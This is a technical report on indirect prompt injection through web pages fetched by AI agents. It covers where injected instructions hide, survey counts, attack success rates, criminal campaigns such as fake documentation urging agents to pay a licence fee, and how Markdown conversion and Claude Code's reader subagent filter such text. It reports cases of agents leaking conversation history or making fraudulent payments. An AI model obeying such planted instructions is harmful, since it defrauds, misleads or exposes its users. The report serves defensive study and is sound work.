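# Prompt injection through fetched web pages: what Markdown conversion and injection filters prevent

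## How text on a web page becomes an instruction to an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, reading email, running code and filling in forms. Many agents read web pages written by strangers. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task, so that it follows them instead of its user's. The content can be an email, a shared document or a code repository, but this report covers web pages.

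The broader term, prompt injection, dates from 2022. In the early examples, the attacker was the person typing into the chat. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker without access to the chat can leave text where a model is likely to retrieve it. They introduced this indirect form as a concept and gave the first taxonomy and systematic analysis of it. They tested it on mock applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions in the page's HTML comments steered the assistant's replies, and Bing Chat accepted requests from a page that it would have blocked from a user. Those systems are long out of date, but agents still take in web pages in much the same way.

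### One fetch, from request to context

Suppose a user pastes in the address of an article and asks for a summary. The model cannot open a network connection, so it generates a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and the address to fetch. Ordinary software around the model then runs the fetch tool, a program that downloads the page and returns some version of its text.

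The web server's response begins with headers, short named fields for the content type, caching rules and so on, which browsers use but do not display. The body follows. It is usually HTML, with the readable text sitting among tags, scripts, styling rules, comments and data for search engines. A browser applies the styling and draws the page. Many fetch tools instead convert the HTML into something shorter, often Markdown, a lightly marked-up text format that keeps headings, lists and links but drops styling and scripts. Other tools keep more. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four common forms of a page: plain text, HTML, the raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser rendered it.

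The software then puts the result into the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output. The documentation for Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* shows the model's request, followed by a result block with the page's address, title, text and retrieval time, and then an answer that can cite passages from the page. Anthropic estimates that an average page of 10 kilobytes takes up about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and a large documentation page about 25,000. The user's request may be fifteen words long, so when the model writes its summary, most of the text in its context can come from someone the user has never heard of.

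### Why a label is not a boundary

The agent's software labels each piece of text with its source before passing it to the model. OpenAI (2025) describes such labels in its guide to the format it trained its gpt-oss models on. Each message begins with a marker, followed by a role (system, developer, user, assistant, or the name of a tool) and then the content, and a renderer turns the entire conversation into one sequence of tokens. The guide also ranks the roles in case their instructions conflict, with tool output at the bottom. A fetched page arrives as tool output, so in principle the model should always follow the user's instructions over conflicting ones in the page.

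The ranking is only a tendency the model learned in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing? (2026)*, a paper on detecting injections, describes how the same layers of the network process trusted and untrusted tokens, with no hard isolation between them.

David C (2025), of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands in, say, a form field, and a careless program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next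 token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a comparable cure.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found experimentally that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its role label.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models (2026)* goes further and proves that perfect prevention is impossible when instructions and data share one internal representation and the architecture does not enforce a separation between them. The proof applies only to such architectures, and it does not establish how often attacks succeed in practice. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* lists some ways researchers might enforce separation, such as data blocks that the system cannot execute, or an external policy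 engine that decides which content may authorise an action. The survey describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good practice that does not create a hard boundary.

### Where on a page the instruction can sit

The carrier of an injected instruction is the part of a page or server response that holds it. The carrier matters because Markdown conversion treats different parts of a page differently. Khodayari and colleagues catalogued the main carriers in a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses.

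Site operators can add custom response headers, and some have used them for text addressed to AI systems. Human visitors never see this text, and it doesn't reach a model whose fetch tool passes on only the response body.

HTML comments are notes in the page's source that browsers skip. Scripts and style sheets can contain comments too.

Metadata includes the page title, the description tags used for search results and link previews, and structured data that describes a product or an article in a form search engines can parse. Nearly all of it is meant for machines, so an instruction there looks less out of place than it would in the page's main text. Some metadata is also useful to an agent, such as the title, which has a field in the result block of Anthropic's tool.

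Rendering-hidden text is ordinary text in the HTML that styling hides from human visitors. The styling may turn off the text's display, shrink it to a pixel, match its colour to the background, move it outside the window or cover it with another element. A tool that keeps the text but discards the styling also discards the evidence that the text was hidden.

Alt text describes an image for people who cannot see it, and accessibility labels do the same for buttons and other controls. Screen readers speak both aloud, but sighted visitors normally don't see them. In HTML they are attributes inside tags, so a tool that collects only the text between tags will miss them. However, Markdown has a syntax for image descriptions, and some converters copy the alt text into it.

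Attackers can also use invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes some with no width or no visible shape. Because these characters are part of the text rather than its styling, they can survive a conversion that removes every style rule.

The last carrier is plain visible text, such as a product review, a forum comment, or a sidebar notice. An attacker does not need to hide it, because the user has sent an agent to the page instead of reading it themselves. A converter treats this text like any other content on the page.

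*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tests several of these against a text extractor. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions, placed in a comment, an undisplayed block, white text on a white background, an image's alt text, a one-pixel element and a visible note to AI assistants. The comment and the alt text never reached the model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text, just as the collection days did. The test covered only one page and one extraction method, and a converter that keeps alt text would have let through five.

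### What the instruction can ask for

The mildest injected instruction is to give the user a distorted answer. Saxton's page gave the price of a bin subscription as £52, and one of the six instructions was to tell the user that it was free. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries and slanted answers, and also considered injections that hide a source or add an undisclosed advertisement. This kind of attack only requires the agent to read the page and reply.

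To leak data, an agent must also have access to private information and a way to send it out. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, by the browser company Brave, describes a test of Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses the web for agents. Brave asked Tabstack to summarise a page that Brave controlled. Tabstack produced no summary and sent the conversation history to Brave's server. Brave reported the flaw on 13 May 2026, and Mozilla confirmed a fix on 1 June. The article also describes a test of Cotypist, an autocomplete program that runs entirely on the user's own computer. Instructions in a local document distorted Cotypist's suggestions and could make it suggest the user's credentials. Cotypist can do less damage because it cannot act by itself and a person has to press a key to accept each suggestion.

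The third kind of harm is an unwanted action. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An unwanted action can also look routine. In one test scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the injected text contains an instruction for an email agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

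These categories overlap. For example, Tabstack had to take an action, submitting a web form, to leak anything. The distinction is still useful because each kind of harm depends on different agent abilities, so a defence can stop one without stopping another.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can work on the page text before the model receives it. Markdown conversion does this as a side effect, since people mostly adopt it to save tokens. An injection filter deliberately checks fetched text for injected instructions, then flags or blocks the page (a detector) or deletes the suspect part (a removing filter). Both protect the model only by keeping text out of its context, so any instruction they miss reaches the model as it would have without them. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

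Developers also train models to prioritise the user's instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction, and they mark off outside content so that the model is more likely to treat it as data. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither creates the missing boundary between instructions and data.

Finally, ordinary code can limit the actions an agent may take, whatever the model outputs. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those from the user or from earlier search results, so the model cannot invent an address containing private data. Developers can also restrict the tool to a list of approved domains. Anthropic warns that some risk of leaks remains. David C would put most of the design effort into safeguards like these, which do not depend on a language model's judgement. They do not prevent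 distorted answers, because an agent with no permission to send, buy or delete anything can still tell its user that the bins are free.

### How to count success

The usual measure of an attack, and so of a defence, is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the model did what the injected instruction asked:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ total attempts

Dziemian and colleagues used this formula in a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Removing duplicates left 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and Anthropic describes its later Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

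The success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dividing the same successes by the 67,634 submissions gives a rate of 12.8%. The rate also depends on how success is defined. In most of the competition's scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give no hint of it in its final reply, which is a stricter test than the action alone. But attackers could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, an advantage that few real attackers have.

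An attack success rate is also different from a filter's detection rate. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection in the input from the success of the attack. A filter can miss an injection that the model would not have followed anyway.

A per-attempt success rate also understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

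Measured success rates rise more slowly than the formula implies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested five injected tasks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and repeated each attack 25 times. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that average success rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25, where the formula gives almost 100%. This is probably because the 57% averages very different tasks, some of which succeeded most of the time and others so rarely that 25 attempts were not enough. The news site VentureBeat reported a similar pattern from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded. Attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

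All of these rates depend on which attacks the testers used. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the system they target, and tested them on tasks they had not used during development. The best of these succeeded against the same model 81% of the time, so a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks may reflect the choice of attacks more than the strength of the defence.

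## A survey of 1.2 billion web addresses: which injected instructions exist and where they sit

In the tests above, researchers and competitors wrote the attacks. In a survey published in April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues instead looked for injected instructions already on the web. Their survey helps in judging Markdown conversion because it records where in the page each instruction sat.

### How the researchers searched

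Most of the material came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 crawl, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning network addresses rather than following links.

The researchers searched for known phrases because running a machine-learning classifier over that many pages would have cost too much. They collected typical wordings from papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then varied the verbs, targets and identities to generate more. The resulting 3,963 indicator phrases matched 31,206 passages.

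Many of those matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand to decide whether each passage gave an automated reader an instruction or only described one. But they accepted every match in response headers without individual review, because a header has little ordinary reason to contain such a phrase. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out that the largest group of instances therefore received the least scrutiny, and that test servers or copied configurations could also produce a match.

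The review confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. These totals can't be used to estimate prevalence, because the sample included Censys and Shodan snapshots only if they already matched a phrase. Common Crawl alone had 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 hosts. At that rate, an agent that fetched 20,000 random pages a day would fetch an affected one about once a week.

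How often an agent meets injections depends on which sites it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and a concentration of injections between ranks 100,000 and one million. Rates were higher for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services, even among some of the more popular sites, so an agent that applies for jobs or compares prices probably meets injections at an above-average rate.

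### What the instructions ask for

The researchers labelled each instruction by its apparent purpose, sometimes with more than one label. The largest category is disruption, with 8,894 instances (58%). Nearly all of these are meant to make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers or the word "cabbage" five million times. A small group of 157 contains commands, some of which would delete files or database tables if an agent ran them.

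Another 4,093 instances (27%) are meant to protect data by forbidding AI systems to reuse personal information or copyrighted text. Bot detection accounts for 3,096 (20%). For example, a job advertisement may tell AI applicants to begin with a phrase that identifies them, and some sites set traps that tell the agent to contact a particular address. Reputation accounts for 1,521 (10%), including demands for positive reviews, requests to cite a page as the authority on its subject, and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. Another 2,632 tell the model to abandon its task for no purpose the researchers could identify.

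Only 13 instances, on 10 hosts, were attempts to steal data. Nine targeted the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The other four targeted secrets such as access keys.

The researchers class disruption as an offensive purpose, but some of it comes from site owners who want to keep scrapers away. One notice contains a request for random numbers, followed by terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. In the Common Crawl data, 81% of instances were in content that the site operator controls. Third parties, such as people posting job advertisements, contributed 18%. Ordinary users contributed 220 instances (2%), in comments and forum posts on 81 hosts.

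That last group is small, but it matters because a stranger's comment can appear on a site that an agent's user has good reason to trust, so avoiding sites with hostile owners doesn't remove the risk. Commenters also can't set the site's response headers, so their comments usually reach the page as ordinary text, which a converter keeps.

### Copies and persistence

People often reuse the same wording. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions into 363 templates, and 54 of these cover 95% of all instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

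Some large counts come from a few sites. Five of the ten most widespread templates appear on only one or two hosts each, yet together they account for 4,274 instances, or 28% of the total. A single text copied across many sites can also inflate the number of hosts. A header named X-LLM appears 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts, and a template that asks for endless repetition of a fixed string appears 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. These figures are so close that they probably describe the same text. If so, one header accounts for half of the hosts in the survey. Most of those hosts must have come from Censys or Shodan, since Common Crawl contributed only 285.

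To measure how long injections last, the researchers looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from the relevant period, 93% already had an injection three months before October 2025, 77% six months before, and 66% a year before. Many injections therefore last a long time, so a list of known bad pages would stay useful for longer than one might expect.

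This method only covers the history of pages that still had an injection in October, so it misses injections that disappeared earlier. Injections seemed less stable in January 2026, when the researchers loaded pages where they had previously found them in HTML elements and could no longer find 1,583 of 4,608 instances (34%). Some listings had expired and some forms had changed. A few sites may also have shown the automated browser a different page, although the researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand.

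### What text extraction would drop

How many injected instructions survive conversion depends on where they sit in the page. Suppose that a fetch tool passes on all the text between a page's HTML tags, hidden or not, and nothing else. This describes simple extractors fairly well, and hidden text got through every one that Saxton tried.

A more careful tool also sanitises the page by removing hidden elements and risky attributes from the HTML before the model reads it. The table applies both designs to the survey's counts.

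| Where the instruction sat | Instances | Text extraction | Extraction plus removal of hidden text |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | drops | drops |
| Structured data | 1,996 | drops | drops |
| Comments | 675 | drops | drops |
| Metadata | 221 | mostly drops | mostly drops |
| HTML elements, hidden by styling | 2,703 | passes | drops |
| HTML elements, visible | 236 | passes | passes |
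| HTML elements, gone or unreachable by January 2026 | 1,669 | passes | unknown |

The first four rows total 10,779 instances, so text extraction would drop about 70% and pass the remaining 4,608. Many extractors would also drop the few of those that are in attributes such as alt text. But a tool that returns the page title would pass the eight instances in titles.

A tool that also removed hidden text would pass the 236 visible instances, or 1.5% of the total. The true figure is higher if some of the 1,669 missing instances were visible when Common Crawl collected them. The tool would pass 1,905 (12%) if all of them were visible, and about 370 (2.4%) if they had the same mix as the instances the researchers could check.

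These estimates assume that the tool recognises hidden text as well as the researchers did, who had the advantage of rendering each page in a real browser. They waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish, found the text on the page and tested it for ten kinds of concealment. Low contrast with the background was the most common, with 2,397 cases, followed by text underneath another element (1,860) and text outside the visible window (1,802). On average, a hidden instance counted under about three kinds.

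Only 281 cases used the simplest method, a style rule that turns off the text's display or visibility. A sanitiser that checked only for this would remove about a tenth of the hidden instances. Finding text underneath another element requires computing the page's layout, which a tool that doesn't render the page can't easily do.

The researchers' definition of hidden is also broad. They counted text as low-contrast if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, but plenty of readable pale grey text on websites falls below that. The test for text outside the window may also have caught text that a visitor could reach by scrolling, which would help explain why 69% of the visible instances were at the top left of the page and almost none were in footers. A sanitiser cannot delete everything below the first screen, or every pale caption,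 without damaging ordinary pages, so it would have to use a narrower definition and would let through more injected instructions than the table suggests.

### How much the headers inflate the result

The 70% figure overstates the effect of conversion. More than half of all instances sat in response headers, and a fetch tool that returns only the response body drops those whether or not it converts the HTML. Of the 7,500 instances outside the headers, extraction drops 2,892 (39%).

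The mix of sources inflates the header share too. Common Crawl had 5,408 header injections in first-party content, or 45% of its instances. These are probably all of its header injections, because normally only a site's operator controls its headers. By subtraction, headers account for about 75% of the instances from Censys and Shodan. An agent that follows links and search results is more likely to reach pages like those in Common Crawl.

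A newer scan gives a better idea of what such headers contain. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) searched the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 Common Crawl. She works at Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for agents. She found 7,959 sites with headers for AI systems, and on 7,271 of them the headers only pointed agents to another resource, such as a file that describes the site for language models. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

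The two studies are roughly consistent. In the survey's Common Crawl portion, first-party injections of every kind came from only 179 hosts, in a sample more than five times as large as Andrews's. The comparison is loose because site counts do not grow in proportion to sample size, but both studies suggest that a few operators produce thousands of header instances by sending the same line with every page. If pranks were as common in the survey's headers as in Andrews's, most of what conversion appears to block posed little threat.

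Conversion also protects only the agents that use the converter. Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that everyday tasks such as checking whether a site was running exposed the models to instructions in her test headers. The models normally ignored these instructions, but they complied in seven of nine runs where the user had asked them to do as the site directed.

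### What a search for known phrases misses

Almost any keyword filter would perform well on the survey's data, because every instance was found by matching one of the 3,963 phrases. A filter with the same list would catch all 15,387. About 99% of the instances are explicit instructions to drop the model's current task, which partly reflects what the researchers searched for. The search would miss a plausible request written in fresh words, in another language or inside an image, which is why Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound.

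In Common Crawl, the survey found 27,860 passages that matched a search phrase, but only 12,075 were real injections. Both figures include 5,408 header instances, which the researchers automatically accepted as real. Without those, about 30% of the matches were real. A filter that blocked every page with a matching phrase would therefore block many harmless pages, a large share of them about prompt injection.

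Google's threat researchers had the same problem when they searched Common Crawl for injections. Most of their early matches came from research papers, educational posts and security articles. They then searched for phrases, used a Gemini model to judge the intent of the matching text and whether it looked out of place, and had people review the results. The model can distinguish an article about injections from an attack, but it only checks pages that the phrase search finds.

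Andrews found that header names are also unreliable. Another 1,709 sites matched her keywords without addressing AI systems, and a detector using only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them.

Neither method would find a page that shows its instructions only to AI agents, so the survey cannot show how many such pages exist. A site operator who wants to deceive agents can send Common Crawl's crawler a harmless version of the page. Some servers already distinguish between visitors. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. Sorting visitors is not itself an attack, but it is the first step in this kind of attack. A researcher who made Claude's web fetch tool leak data used a page that served its instructions only to the agent. The survey also leaves out most social media and anything behind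 a login, where agents handle much of their users' private business.

### Pages built to do harm

Security companies, which look specifically for malicious pages, have found some with clearer criminal aims, so the survey's 13 attempts at data theft may make the web seem safer for agents than it is.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page, addressed to AI systems that review advertisements, claimed that a compliance team had already checked the ad and pressed the reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it is the first known malicious injection aimed at such a system. It knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a deployed ad checker.

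Unit 42 ranks attacks by what the attacker wants. It rates nonsense output and attempts to block scrapers as low severity, fraudulent payments as high, and the destruction of data as critical. On this scale, most of the survey's instances would rank low, and some of the 157 command injections would be among the most serious. However, intent alone is a poor measure of danger. For example, Google found pages that told assistants to delete all the files on a user's machine, but judged the simple example it published unlikely to succeed.

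Zscaler documented two campaigns that targeted AI agents. Mascellino reports that one site posed as documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and asked agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Both campaigns manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the page. This is one reason that the share of random pages containing injections can be a misleading measure of how often agents encounter them.

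Zscaler then ran its own agent against the sites with 26 models, four of which made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model made that mistake when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. It is unclear whether anyone lost money to an agent's mistake. SC Media reported that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the exact amount the page requested. A Zscaler research director suggested to SC Media that the attackers kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

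Researchers at another security company, Forcepoint, found similar attempts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a page containing complete details of a PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments. Another page used a metadata tag to steer agents towards a donation link. trackr.live notes that neither Forcepoint nor the coverage of its work establishes that an agent obeyed.

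Only Google's scan measured change over time. Its malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction, grew by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 crawls. Google did not publish the underlying counts and described the attempts at data theft as few and unsophisticated, so the increase could amount to a small number of pages. Google still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more capable and therefore more valuable targets.

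The injections on these malicious pages sit in different places from those in the survey. According to trackr.live's summary of the Unit 42 report, 37.8% used visible plain text, 19.8% hid text in HTML attributes and 16.9% hid it with styling. Text extraction would drop most of the text in attributes, and a good sanitiser would also remove text hidden by styling. Neither would remove visible text, so at least 37.8% of Unit 42's cases would remain, compared with 1.5% to 12% of the survey's. Unit 42's figures cover what one company's products detected, so they are no more representative of the web than the survey is, but criminal intent is more common in Unit 42's collection.

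The two campaigns Zscaler reported used both structured data, which an extractor drops, and text styled to sit off-screen, which an extractor keeps. A sanitiser could remove the off-screen text too. However, the fake Python site also tried to defraud human developers, so some of its false claims were presumably visible, and an agent reading the cleaned page would still have to decide whether to believe them.

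## Two fetch tools that convert pages: Claude Code and OpenClaw

The estimates above assume a fetch tool that follows one simple rule, such as keeping all the text between the tags, but deployed tools are more complicated. Two with detailed public documentation are Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. Both can convert a web page to Markdown. Claude Code usually gives the page to a separate model, which answers one question about it, while OpenClaw gives the page's text to the agent that asked for it, with a warning attached.

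### How a converter works

A converter first parses the HTML into a tree, where every element, stretch of text and comment is a node. A paragraph node might contain some text, a link and then more text. Parsing doesn't apply styling. A style written on an element stays on its node as an attribute, and a style sheet is an element with text inside it.

Some tools then select the part of the tree that looks like the main content. The converter replaces each remaining element with its Markdown equivalent and joins the pieces in order. Anything without an equivalent becomes plain text or disappears, depending on the converter.

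*Turndown*, a JavaScript library by Dom Christie with over a million downloads a week, converts HTML using a set of rules. Each rule has a filter, which selects elements, and a replacement function, which returns their Markdown. The paragraph rule puts a blank line before and after the contents, and the emphasis rule puts an underscore at each end. For each element, Turndown applies the first rule that matches, checking them in this order: the rule for blank elements, rules the developer has added, rules for standard Markdown elements such as headings and links, rules that keep elements as HTML, rules that remove elements, and a default rule that outputs the text of anything else.

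Take this fragment of a page:

```html
<!-- A note in the source -->
<p>The subscription costs <em>£52</em>.</p>
<p style="display:none">A sentence no visitor sees.</p>
<img src="bin.jpg" alt="A green bin">
```

With its default settings, Turndown turns it into:

```
The subscription costs _£52_.

A sentence no visitor sees.

![A green bin](bin.jpg)
```

Turndown removes the comment because its rules handle only elements and text. It keeps the alt text because its built-in rules, which the software company Tessl lists in its guide to the library, include one for images. The hidden sentence becomes an ordinary paragraph because no rule checks the style attribute.

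Turndown's list of elements to remove is empty by default, so it outputs the text of scripts and style sheets unless the developer adds them to the list. Something like this may have happened in Claude Code. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a practitioner's notes on testing the fetch tool in Anthropic's API, mentions that style rules had used up all the space for page content in Claude Code. Claude noticed no style rules in the API tool's output.

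Turndown also puts a backslash before characters that would otherwise count as formatting, so that a heading beginning with "1." doesn't turn into a list item. This protects the layout, but it usually leaves an injected sentence in plain English unchanged.

Conversion saves space, though Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, estimated that a full page still takes up 10 to 100 kilobytes afterwards, enough to be expensive and to crowd code out of the main model's context. Any protection against injection is a side effect. Nulty (2026), in *What Is Prompt Injection?*, written for the web-scraping company Firecrawl, points out that conversion can make malicious text visible but doesn't remove it. The styling that hid the text is gone, which helps if a person reviews the Markdown, but usually nobody does.

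### Picking out the article

Menus, cookie notices and related links can take up more of a page than the article does, so many tools remove them before converting. Firefox's Reader View does this with Mozilla's *Readability.js*, which other programmers have reimplemented in several languages. According to the documentation for two of these versions, *legible* and zerodep, the algorithm removes scripts and then any element whose class or id (names that web developers attach to elements) suggests a sidebar, footer or comment section. It gives each remaining paragraph points for its length, commas, and class and id, and adds those points to the scores of the elements that contain it. The highest-scoring container becomes the article, together with any neighbours that also score well. Finally, the algorithm deletes forms and other leftovers.

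Readability can remove an injection by luck. It would discard a comment section under a news article, along with any instruction planted there, if the site gave the section a conventional name. It would probably keep the posts in a forum thread, where they are the main content. It would also keep an instruction inside the article, because the instruction scores like the sentences around it.

Readability can also return text that a simple extractor drops. Besides the article, it returns a title, an author, a short excerpt and the site's name, and by default it takes these from the page's structured data when it can. Most of the injections the survey found in structured data would still be dropped, because Readability reads only a few fields, but a tool that passes on the excerpt could pass on an injection placed there.

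Readability keeps the article's images in its HTML output, so a Markdown converter can still copy their alt text. The library also has a visibility check, but Mozilla documents it only as part of a helper function that guesses whether a page has an article worth extracting. The check treats an element as hidden if its own style attribute turns off its display, if it has HTML's `hidden` attribute, or if it is marked as hidden from screen readers, so text in the same colour as its background still counts as visible.

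Mozilla says that sanitising unsafe content is not a goal of Readability and recommends a separate library for that, such as DOMPurify. This advice addresses scripts that would run when a browser displays the extracted article. DOMPurify removes such code but leaves the text unchanged, so a developer who follows the advice can still pass every injected instruction to the model.

### Claude Code puts a second model in between

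To get information from a web page, Claude Code's main agent supplies the address and a question. According to Anthropic's documentation, the main agent does not receive the full text of most pages. Instead, a separate call to a reader model processes the page and returns an answer.

People signed in with a claude.ai account on Claude Code version 2.1.287 or later can have a web-fetch subagent, a second agent with its own context window. The main agent sends it the address and the question. The subagent then calls the WebFetch tool, reads the page and returns only its answer to the main agent. By default the subagent runs on Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, fast models. Without the subagent, the main agent calls WebFetch, and the model that handles Claude Code's background work reads the page.

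Anthropic's current documentation gives little detail about the conversion. An earlier version, which the scraping company Zyte quotes, described converting HTML to Markdown and using a small model to answer the agent's question about it. In October 2025, Shilkov inferred much the same process from watching Claude Code run. Claude Code converted pages with Turndown, cut the result to 100 kilobytes and inserted it into a prompt for Haiku 3.5. The page came first, between lines of dashes, followed by the question and a request to answer only from the content above, with short quotations.

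Shilkov thought that this prompt filtered out injection attempts, though not reliably. The filter seems weak because the prompt had no rule against following instructions in the page, and the system prompt was empty. The page and the question also shared a single user message, so the ranking of roles described earlier did not place the page below the question. Anthropic has released many versions since and may have changed all of this.

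Some pages need no conversion, because WebFetch asks servers for Markdown in preference to HTML and some sites keep a Markdown version for agents. Shilkov found that plain text passed through unconverted, and Markdown presumably does too, so everything in the file reaches the reader model. People using a browser get the HTML version, so an injected instruction in the Markdown could go unnoticed for a long time. Only someone who controls the server can exploit this, which rules out commenters and most advertisers.

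Saxton (2026), in *The limits of Claude's web access*, found that most failed requests in his tests of Claude Code stopped before Claude saw any text. Claude Code first checks each site's name against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains, and in these tests it refused to fetch Reddit, the BBC, The Economist and The Verge. Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria, but blocking Reddit keeps out a large amount of text written by strangers.

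### What the separate context gains

Anthropic lists the separate context window among Claude Code's safeguards against prompt injection, while warning that no system is immune to every attack.

The clearest benefit of using a subagent is that it keeps the page away from things worth stealing or misusing. The main agent's context can hold the user's source code, earlier conversation and the output of shell commands. The subagent starts with only an address and a question, so a page that misleads it can expose little private data. The reader that Shilkov observed could do even less, because it only produced text.

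The question Claude asks about a page also filters its content. Anthropic warns users that the reply can leave out anything Claude didn't ask about. This can omit information the user needs, but it can also keep out injected instructions, since an instruction to email a file doesn't belong in an answer about bin prices. A request to summarise the whole page filters much less than a request for one price.

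An attacker who wants the main agent to take an action usually has to get past both models. As a made-up example, if the reader passes on 10% of injected instructions in some form and the main agent follows 5% of those it receives, the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. Shilkov made the same argument without numbers and added that the main agent receives only a paraphrase, so the attacker can't control the exact words that reach it.

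That calculation fails for false information. If a page causes the reader to report that a £52 subscription is free, the main agent receives "the subscription is free" as the answer to its own question. The main agent has no other text to check the answer against and no particular reason to reject it, so the attack succeeds nearly as often as the reader makes this error.

The reader is also likely to be the weaker of the two models. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* guide warns that small models are easier to steer, and cites the public competition described earlier, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models are old, and the competition measured harmful actions rather than false summaries, so the gap for a reader could be larger or smaller. The arrangement is still a sensible way to limit harmful actions, because the model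 that reads the hostile text has little power to act. But the stronger model has to rely on the weaker one's summary for facts from the page.

Sometimes a page doesn't need to mislead the reader, because the malicious instruction answers the main agent's question. Suppose the main agent asks how to fix an error in a Python library and the search leads to the fake documentation that Zscaler found. A faithful reader would report that the page recommends buying a $3 licence key. Coding agents often ask this kind of question, since they read documentation to find out which commands to run.

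Paraphrasing can also remove the clues that might have made the main agent suspicious. A block of commands addressed to AI systems looks strange in the middle of a product page, but "the vendor requires a licence key before installation" looks like any other finding. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, and a summary from Haiku sounds like an assistant. The extra step would help if the reader model noticed the instructions and mentioned that the page contains instructions for AI systems.

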